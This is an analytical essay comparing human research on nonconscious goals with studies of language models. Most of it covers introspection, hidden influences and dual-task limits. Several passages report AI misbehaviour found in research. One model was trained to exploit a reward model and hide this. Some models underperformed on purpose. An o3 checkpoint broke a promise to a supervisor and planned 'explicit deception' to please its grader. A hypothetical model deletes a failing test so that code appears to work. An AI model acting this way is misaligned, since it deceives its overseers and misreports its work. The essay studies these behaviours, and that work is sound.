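Dai and colleagues found an average effect of 0.37 in studies that checked for awareness with funnelled debriefing and 0.36 in studies that didn't. Hidden primes had an effect of 0.41 and visible ones 0.36, which was not a significant difference. If the effect came from people who had seen through the experiment, it might be smaller in studies that checked for awareness, so these results are some evidence against the idea that participants were simply doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. But if publication bias inflated both groups of studies, their averages could match whatever the participants knew.

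People can sometimes guess the purpose of visible primes. Debriefing in Harris's first experiment revealed that three of the 106 students had worked out that the achievement words were supposed to affect the later puzzles, and the researchers excluded them. Three such people could noticeably change the results of a group of 24, though they could hardly create an effect in a large study.

The other 16% of Dai's effects came from hidden primes, which provide better evidence that people were unaware of the prime but don't show whether they were aware of the goal. Neither of the two large meta-analyses recorded whether participants knew what they were trying to do. The 2001 negotiation experiment is unusual because it compared people's reports of a goal with their behaviour.

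### The features that the experiments tested

The best tests of awareness in goal-priming experiments check whether participants noticed the prime. Researchers have often tested whether participants knew the prime influenced them, but they have done so badly, mostly by asking questions after the task. They have hardly tested whether participants were aware of the goal itself.

The evidence about intention is indirect. Experimenters assign the primes at random, so participants don't choose which goal the words bring to mind. But a student who reads "strive" may consciously decide to try harder, and her effort would then be intentional. To rule this out, researchers need evidence about whether participants were aware of the goal, and that evidence is missing.

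Efficiency has received even less attention. The large meta-analyses don't compare primed people who have a demanding second task with primed people who don't. The closest evidence on control comes from Dai and colleagues, who found that the priming effect reversed when a goal had little value. They interpret this as people holding back, but some participants were in the low-value group because they had never cared much about achievement, so they may have had no urge to resist.

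The features of automaticity would still be separable if every goal-priming result turned out to be false. A typist, for example, types on purpose while giving little attention to each key. Harris and colleagues note that researchers have directly replicated simpler kinds of priming many times, such as the faster recognition of "nurse" after "doctor". These experiments often test each person on many trials, so they can detect very small effects, such as an effect of only 0.06 in one set of data that Harris and colleagues cite. Much of the evidence that the features are separable comes from laboratory tasks of this kind, including masked priming, visual search and the Stroop task. Some of those experiments were also small, but the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them.

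## Awareness and intention in goals attributed to AI systems

A student who pursues a primed goal without knowing it is still conscious of other goals. If asked, she would say she wants to finish the puzzles, get her course credit and have lunch. The claim about her is striking because her answer would leave out the primed goal but otherwise be accurate.

When people call an AI system's goal "nonconscious", they may mean that the system has no experience at all. In that sense all of its goals are nonconscious, like a thermostat's, so the word doesn't distinguish one from another. They may instead mean that the goal guides the system's behaviour but is missing from its reports about itself. Only this second meaning resembles the claim that people have nonconscious goals, because it allows a system to report some of its goals and omit others.

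On the second reading, AI systems resemble people in what psychologists have measured, which is a mismatch between what people do and what they report. The resemblance can't extend to experience, because this reading replaces consciousness with the evidence for it. Psychologists ask for reports to learn what people are conscious of, but a system's reports may not reveal anything about consciousness.

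An AI system's unreported goal is a good parallel to a person's nonconscious goal only if there is evidence that the goal guides the system's behaviour, that the system reports comparable goals accurately, and that it isn't concealing this one. If the system's reports are wrong about all its goals, leaving one out is weak evidence that it is nonconscious. If training taught the system to hide the goal, the system is more like someone planning a surprise party, who is conscious of her goal but keeps it secret.

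### Reports of trained behaviour

Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained models on narrow sets of examples. The models could then describe the behaviour they had learned, although no example described it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues used the same three settings as Betley's team in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to prefer gambles to sure payments, another to write insecure code, and others to steer a conversation until the other person said a secret word, "ring" or "spring".

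They then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. All of the gambling model's answers fitted its training, as did 82% of the insecure coder's. In the word game, the figures were 72% for "ring" and 68% for "spring". Of the three, only the word game has an obvious desired state to work towards. The reports were least accurate there, though its questions were also harder.

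Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced most of these effects by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity. This suggests a simple explanation for some of the accurate reports. A constant push towards risk could make a model both choose the gamble and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, even if it never examines its own choices.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used preferences that are harder to sum up in a word. They trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character had five hidden weights, drawn at random, for the features of some product. The value of an option was

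value = sum of (weight × position of the feature within its range, from 0 to 1)

Suppose a character considers only two features of a washing machine, giving noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −40. A quiet but expensive machine, at 0.25 of the noise range and 0.75 of the price range, has a value of −25 − 30 = −55. A loud but cheap one, at 0.75 of the noise range and 0.25 of the price range, has a value of −75 − 10 = −85, so the character prefers the quiet one.

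The training examples contained choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. At an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

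At the early checkpoint, preferences clearly guided the model's behaviour even though it mostly failed to report them. But the preferences belonged to the characters, so the model was more like an assistant who has learned what her boss likes and can't explain it than like someone unaware of her own goal. The failure also depended on how the model answered. When the researchers let it reason in writing first, its reports were comparatively accurate even early in training, though they tried this on only one training run. It may have worked out the weights by imagining a few choices. In tests on people, Newell and Shanks's sensitivity standard guards against the same risk of missing awareness because of how it is tested.

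The improvement seems to have depended on where the model stored the preferences. A network processes text in a series of layers, and the preferences apparently moved to earlier layers as training went on. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words could then use the preferences. Consistent with this, a smaller model that couldn't report its preferences got much better at it when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

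Information can also be present in a network without the network using it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. Early in training, a simple classifier reading the model's activity identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance (11.1%). The classifier also beat chance, at 37.2%, on an untrained network with random weights. So a researcher who finds a trace of a goal inside a model still has to show that it affects what the model does.

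### Influences that the answer leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

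These omissions resemble those of the shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings. In both cases, the unmentioned factor is an influence, which isn't the same as a goal. A model that follows an expert's suggestion may simply be pursuing the goal of answering correctly. The design also tests only whether models mention an influence without being asked.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) separates the reasoning text from the final answer in 10,506 responses where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested.

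| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

If the reasoning counts as a report, most of the influences missing from the answers were reported. A person who thinks about a hint but leaves it out of her answer is still aware of it. The last row comes closest to unawareness, but it is hard to interpret because some models might have given the same wrong answer without the hint. Young also searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons and can miss a paraphrase.

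Other unmentioned influences have even less to do with goals. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for finding factors that affect a model's decisions, for example on loan applications, but aren't given as reasons in its reasoning text. A model can be biased against some applicants without representing any outcome that it is trying to bring about.

### Whether a report depends on the state it describes

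A model may accurately describe itself as a language model just because it learned to produce that sentence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models' reports depend on their internal states by changing those states. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that went with a word, added it to a model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. The model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one.

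The lack of false alarms makes this good evidence that something inside the model affected the report, but what the model detected is less clear. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. When one of them, Qwen, detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice that they have a preference and invent a reason for it.

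In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they pushed the model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt, without directly altering its internal activity. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt, so they may have been responding to anything odd. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this check on the Claude models that Lindsey had used, and those might do better.

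Other studies reach different conclusions about how much access models have to their own states and tendencies. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that the most advanced models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. It also describes a study in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Models probably have some access to their own states, but it seems patchy, and reliable reports about one kind of state are little evidence that reports about another kind are reliable.

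How demanding the test should be depends on how people know their own minds, which philosophers disagree about. Singh and colleagues set out the main positions. According to some theories, people know their mental states through an inner sense that scans them, or by forming thoughts about them. Peter Carruthers holds that people work out their own states much as they work out other people's. Alex Byrne holds that someone finds out whether she believes it will rain by considering whether it will rain. If Carruthers or Byrne is right, a model that reports a preference by working out what it would choose may be doing roughly what people do.

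No result of this kind shows that a model has experiences. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity passes a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the right state, but hardly anyone would conclude that the rule feels something. Lindsey makes no claim about experience either. He points out that people who can't speak or write presumably still introspect, so a missing report doesn't show that experience is missing.

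### When a known goal goes unreported

An omission is also poor evidence of a hidden goal. The makers of one model trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, asked the model 100 general questions about its behaviour. Unaided, it disclosed 2 of the 52 behaviours they were looking for. They then attached an adapter, a small add-on to the network, which they had trained on other models to produce accurate self-descriptions. With the adapter, the model disclosed 16 behaviours, but it never stated that it was trying to get high scores.

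The adapter's success suggests that the model had concealed at least some of the behaviours and could have reported them. But such adapters aren't fully reliable. Another adapter, trained on a slightly different mix of models, produced claims of deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses from two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% of responses from models that didn't.

The model may have failed to report the goal itself for several reasons. It may still have been concealing the goal, or it may have been unable to put it into words. The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, so it may have been bad at finding what many behaviours had in common. Or the training may have produced dozens of separate habits and no overall goal. A model that had never had such a goal wouldn't report one either, so anyone who didn't know the model's history would need evidence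 from its behaviour to tell whether it had one.

### What could stand in for a conscious choice

An AI system may have no conscious goals, so researchers can't usefully ask whether one started a process. They need a substitute for conscious choice.

One candidate is an instruction. If a user asks a model to repair a program, the request describes a desired state and causes the model to work towards it. The model is then like the participants in the negotiation experiment whom the researchers explicitly told to cooperate. But the user chose the goal, and an instruction rarely covers everything a model does to carry it out. A model that deletes a failing test to make the program appear to work is pursuing an instructed goal by means nobody asked for.

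A plan in the reasoning text is closer to an intention, because the model produces it between the request and the action. But the plan is only commentary if it doesn't affect the action. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young describes, tested whether reasoning affects answers by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. The amount the answers changed varied widely between tasks.

A model might also have something like an intention without writing it down. In another experiment, Lindsey made a model's reply begin with an out-of-place word, "bread", and then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have checked its earlier activity to decide whether the output was its own, though a simpler explanation is that the injected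 pattern made "bread" seem less out of place.

AI systems sometimes act without an instruction or a plan. The gambling model chose risky options because training had made it likely to, much as, in Bargh's auto-motive model, a familiar situation triggers a goal. Training can also strengthen a tendency that no user requested and that never appeared in the system's reasoning text.

### Inferring a goal from what a model does

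In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually a program) scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, and in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, that described what different parties preferred. One belief on its own would have been ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code might adopt it because it infers that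 users like it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader wanted some feature and a rival party, such as the developer, wanted the opposite. In the other, they swapped the preferences. The measure was

gap = how often the feature appears when the grader wants it − how often it appears when the rival wants it

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows the rival. If the documents only make the feature more familiar, that effect should appear in both copies and cancel out.

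In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The researchers used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. It did so 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. The gap was 78 percentage points, compared with 16 (40% against 24%) for an early checkpoint.

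The researchers found a similar trend for harmless matters of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between other parties changed little. Højmark and colleagues concluded that the trend doesn't arise just because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, which would magnify an existing preference for the grader without creating a new one. When they tested the method on models with known tendencies, it usually gave the right answer, but a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run.

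This is fairly strong evidence that something goal-like guides the late checkpoint. Its behaviour changes with its beliefs about what will earn a reward, whereas a fixed habit of finishing tasks would persist regardless, much as people eat stale popcorn at the cinema out of habit. The experiment reveals less about which goal it is. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid further modification, and the researchers' definition deliberately covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself.

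Nobody told the model to favour the grader over its developers, so nothing stood in for a conscious choice of that goal. For individual actions, the transcripts sometimes do show something like a conscious choice. In one, the late checkpoint recalls that OpenAI's leaders would count a broken promise as a failure, reasons about what the grader usually rewards, and plans to break the promise, which it describes as "explicit deception". Similarly, the primed students had not consciously chosen their goal, but they worked on their puzzles deliberately.

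The same transcript counts against calling the goal nonconscious in the second sense, because the reasoning text states the goal. The model only kept it from the user. In a separate set of tests, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least 7% of the transcripts must contain such an action without any written reasoning about the grader. Those transcripts are better candidates for nonconscious goals, but to complete the parallel with people, researchers would need to ask the models what they had been trying to do and show that the models weren't hiding the answer.

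### Whether a goal needs consciousness

Some philosophers would deny that a system without experience can have goals, however it behaves. Others attribute goals by functional role, so that a state is a goal if it combines with beliefs to select actions. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a related view, on which a system has a desire if treating it as having one reliably predicts what it does. The reward-seeking experiment is close to a direct test of such views, because it changes a belief and checks whether the action changes accordingly. In 2025 David Chalmers proposed more neutral terms, such as "quasi-desire". A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as showing a desire, which leaves open whether it is conscious.

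Psychologists who study nonconscious goals in effect define goals functionally, since they count a representation as a goal whether or not it is conscious. Their experiments, even if they hold up, don't settle whether a goal must be capable of becoming conscious. John Searle argued that an unconscious state is mental only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. A primed student's goal could meet this condition, since Bargh and Gollwitzer say that people can become aware of their unconscious motivations. Searle's view therefore allows nonconscious goals in people but rules them out in a system with no experience, because none of its states could become conscious.

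A functionalist can reply that the possibility of becoming conscious doesn't help explain what the student does or why the late checkpoint breaks its promise. A defender of Searle can answer that the same kind of explanation fits a thermostat, whose "goal" most people would call a figure of speech. The functionalist could then set a higher standard, such as requiring a system to change its methods when it learns that they no longer work. Unlike a thermostat, the late checkpoint arguably meets that standard. But flexibility comes in degrees, and any minimum would be partly a matter of choice.

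The functional account is enough to predict whether a model will keep a promise, because the prediction is the same whether or not the model has experiences. It may not be enough to decide whether frustrating a model's goal harms the model, and the case for requiring consciousness is stronger for that question.

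## Efficiency and control in language models

Researchers can test efficiency and control in a language model without knowing whether it has experiences, because both features affect what the model can do. To test efficiency, they first have to decide what would count as limited attention in a model.

### What a model can do in one pass

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It produces each new token in a single forward pass, in which information from the text so far goes through a fixed stack of layers. A pass can include a vast number of calculations side by side, but only a limited number that depend on one another's results. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated an upper limit on this second number for Google's Gemma 3 models. For the largest, it is

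11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. This comes to 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts, and doubling the text adds only 20. Each step is a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, so thousands of them may amount to very little reasoning.

A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them in later passes. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves bounds on what any transformer (the kind of network behind most chatbots) can do without the content of this written reasoning, no matter how developers train it. In a model, then, a rough counterpart of an efficient process is one it can complete without writing anything down first.

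*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning in three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The largest model's accuracy shows the pattern.

| Test | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 39.9% | 93.8% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 31.9% | 87.3% |
| Knowledge of many subjects (MMLU) | 82.0% | 84.4% |
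| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 94.5% | 95.2% |

Direct answers became less accurate as problems needed more steps, while accuracy with written reasoning stayed about the same. Kurtulush warns that the models may have seen some of the knowledge questions in training. That weakens the results as a test of the network's design, but it matters less for efficiency, because on Logan's theory people also become efficient by remembering answers they once had to work out.

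Larger and more recent models can do more in one pass. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, but was near chance with four steps. GPT-4, a much older model, answered 9.7% of two-step questions. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt prompted it to answer immediately and marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have gone unreported. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the current limit may be higher.

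Gemini was much better at recalling facts side by side than in sequence. It got 89.0% of questions right when it had to recall and add two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the total, it got 36.0% right.

This limit differs considerably from the limit on human attention. A person can concentrate on a difficult sum and relax for an easy one, but a standard model does about as much computation for an easy token as for a hard one. Greenblatt also found that adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after a question raised Gemini's score on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. The irrelevant numbers would distract most people, but the extra tokens give a model more places to compute.

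Transformers have a mechanism called "attention", which sets how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. It resembles where a person directs their attention more than how much attention they have available, but the shared name is not evidence that the two work alike.

### Giving a model two tasks

The dual-task method measures interference directly, so it might seem to avoid these problems. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters a problem to solve along with a second task, which was to remember three words, count keywords or do arithmetic.

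| Main task | Alone | With memory | With counting | With arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Following a chain of statements | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Completing an analogy | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Keeping words in mind did not reduce accuracy in maths but reduced it by 6.5 percentage points in analogies. This difference could arise if the tasks shared a single pool of attention and analogies needed more of it, but many other kinds of interference could also produce it. Scrambling the order of the statements across problems had a much larger effect, lowering maths accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1%, although it added no second task.

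A second task also makes the prompt longer and messier. To control for this, Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, put sums between the words of implausible sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and told seven models either to solve the sums or to ignore them. People busy with another task tend to assume the more plausible meaning, that the bartender did the blending. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini leaned further towards plausible meanings when they had to solve the sums, although o3-mini and o4-mini still answered almost everything correctly. The other four models generally did about as badly when told to ignore the sums, so the added text alone may explain their errors.

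Without such a control, a large drop can be misleading. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that o4-mini's accuracy on school maths fell from 93% when it solved one problem at a time to 27% when it solved three in a row and also had to follow a formatting instruction. The formatting instruction may therefore account for only part of the fall.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested more recent models on counting. They showed each model rows of identical items and measured the longest row it could usually count exactly. Half the measurements were 50 items or fewer, and none exceeded 627. They then gave two models a second task alongside counting, repeating each measurement five times. Claude Sonnet 5's limit fell to 67% of its usual value when it also had to follow a chain of pointers from one entry to the next. Control additions of similar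 length left the two models' limits at 90% to 103%. Gemini 3.7 Flash's limit fell to 81% when it also had to apply a rule to a grid, but this was not clearly lower than the 91% for a grid that needed no work. Another added task had no effect beyond that of the controls in either model. Dai and Fan conclude that the results don't show whether the tasks share a resource.

Schneider and Fisk's participants had to watch for two targets during the same rapid displays. But a model can write one answer and then work on the other with the whole prompt still available, so its two tasks may hardly overlap.

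Written reasoning also doesn't always help when a task is too much for one pass. In 77 comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, the median change in the counting limit was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that notes don't help because nothing distinguishes the items from each other, so the model can't match a note to an item. If they are right, needing written reasoning is different from needing more capacity.

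### Repeated words

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, used the word "automatic" for a different result. They tested 15 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and eight were instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. Each model classified words such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Every target word appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. The measure was

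margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

and priming was the rise in this margin since the word's first appearance. With natural logarithms, a rise of 5 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 148.

By the fourth appearance, priming in the base models ranged from 5.04 to 6.89, and the number of words between appearances made no reliable difference. In most instruction-tuned models, priming was weaker and faded as the gap grew. In two instruction-tuned models, repetition made the correct answer less likely on average, with a change of −4.14 in the largest Qwen model. In a second experiment, where models filled in a missing word, priming again faded only in instruction-tuned models, but it remained positive on average in all of them.

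Ren and Wang also replaced the earlier answers with dots while leaving the repeated words in place. Priming in the base models fell to an average of 0.70, about 15% of its full size. Seven of the eight instruction-tuned models now did worse on repeated words, and the eighth, the largest Qwen model, benefited from repetition at short gaps but did worse at long ones. Ren and Wang take the remaining 15% as a sign that the word itself triggers processing in base models. The other 85% depended on the earlier answers, which a model could look up and reuse.

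Ren and Wang tested 40 people on a similar task. Average response times fell from 648 milliseconds at a word's first appearance to 539 at its fourth, and the benefit shrank with longer gaps between appearances but never reversed. They call this a hybrid of automatic and controlled processing. However, a benefit can fade because the memory fades, whether or not the person controls how they use it. A model's earlier text stays in its context word for word, so there is less reason to expect fading. Fading in the instruction-tuned models may still need a special explanation, and Ren and Wang mention that further training may have taught these models to avoid repetition.

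The experiments say little about the four main features of automaticity:

- **Awareness:** nobody asked the models whether they had noticed the repetition or its influence.
- **Intention:** the models had been asked to classify every word, including the repeated ones. The researchers didn't test whether repetition has an effect when the task gives the model no reason to process the word.
- **Efficiency:** there was no second task. In addition, the researchers read the probabilities straight from the model without letting it reason in writing, so the "controlled" models were answering in one pass just like the "automatic" ones.
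- **Control:** no model received an instruction to ignore earlier appearances of a word.

The researchers came closest to testing control when they swapped the answer labels partway through. Some benefit of repetition survived the swap in three of the seven base models and in none of the instruction-tuned ones. This shows that some of the priming was attached to the word rather than to a particular answer, but it doesn't show that a model would be unable to resist it. The study supports the claim that base models respond to repetition more uniformly, with less dependence on the gap, but calling that response "automatic" would imply features that nobody measured.

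### Following an instruction not to respond

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks, including the Stroop task. In that task, the models saw a colour word with a colour label in place of coloured ink, and had to report the label. When the two conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, whereas people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5% in the original version. The models wrongly gave the word on 37.6% of conflicting trials, and people did so on 4.2%.

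There may be another reason why the models seem much less able than people to resist reading the word. Both the label and the word are text to a model, so there is no obvious reason for one to be more practised than the other. Some models may have misinterpreted which one to report. Good performance without conflict can't rule this out, because a model that always reports the word is right whenever the word and label agree.

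Model size makes a large difference. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters gave word answers only 8.9 percentage points more often than people did, and only four of the nine gave them more often than people at all. None of the nine made an error in a task that required them to withhold a response to certain colours, while people responded wrongly 21.4% of the time. However, people had to answer quickly and the models didn't, so the comparison favours the models.

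Hou and colleagues tested only open models, and even the largest are well behind the current frontier. Size doesn't remove every difference, though, since the larger models still accepted far too many letters that didn't match an earlier one in a memory task. Ren and Wang's results also changed with size, as the gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models widened when model size increased from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Small models' Stroop errors and repetition effects are not a safe guide to what a frontier model would do.

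In other studies, researchers tell a model not to mention something. People told not to think of a white bear may think of one more readily. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a similar rebound in language models immediately after an instruction such as "do not mention X". The rebound grew when longer text or text with distracting meanings followed the instruction, while repetition helped the models suppress the word.

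*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) looked for an idea in the models' internal activity after telling them to suppress it. The idea was much easier to detect after this instruction than when the text never mentioned it, but easier still after an ordinary mention. Suppression therefore seems to have weakened the idea without removing it. The paper did not consistently find the stronger human-style effect, in which suppressing an idea makes it more active than mentioning it does.

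A model told "do not mention bears" has to process the word "bears" to know what to leave out, so a trace of the idea in its internal processing isn't evidence that it can't control its output. To measure that control, a researcher would have to count how often the model mentions bears anyway. She could then check whether a clearer instruction or time to reason reduces the number, as looking away reduces Stroop interference in people.

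### The comparison with hypnosis

Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025), in *Automatic minds*, argue that language models resemble hypnotised people. Their first reason is that a model produces each token in one forward pass, which they call automatic processing "in its purest computational form". They add that models lack a supervisory system to check their output, and that they pursue goals without being aware of any intention. They extend the comparison to scheming, in which an AI system pursues a hidden goal while appearing cooperative.

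The first step concerns efficiency at most, because a model that produces a token in one pass could still produce a different one if instructed. Riva and colleagues reply that even step-by-step written reasoning is automatic, because each step comes from pattern matching. By the same argument, a woman working out 17 × 24 on paper would be thinking automatically, since each small step comes from brain processes she doesn't supervise. A process can have controlled stages even if no single part of it is in control. If everything a model writes is automatic by definition, we also can't use the word to distinguish habits the model could drop on request from those it couldn't.

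The second step relies on the lack of a separate supervisor. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) built an artificial agent with two parts, a simple network that learns default responses and another that can override it. When they trained it on a Stroop task, the default network learned to respond to the word regardless of the instruction, and the other network overrode it when the task was to name the colour. A system without this division may also achieve control. The large models in *CogBattery* withheld responses perfectly without a dedicated supervisor. Riva and colleagues accept that language models have some ability to monitor themselves, which they consider unreliable, and that small models are more "suggestible" than large ones with extensive safety training.

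Hypnosis also casts doubt on inferring one feature of automaticity from another. According to the "cold control" theory, which Riva and colleagues cite, a hypnotised person intends and controls her act but is unaware of the intention. A language model that similarly lacked awareness of its goals might therefore still be able to change or stop what it was doing.

The comparison suggests some useful experiments. Riva and colleagues propose giving models tasks in which a stated goal conflicts with a suspected hidden one, and looking for inconsistent answers or delays. They also propose checking whether a later cue sets off a goal that had no visible effect earlier, as a cue can after hypnosis. Either test could reveal a goal the model hadn't reported. To test whether the model could control that goal, researchers would then have to tell it to abandon the goal and see whether the behaviour continued.
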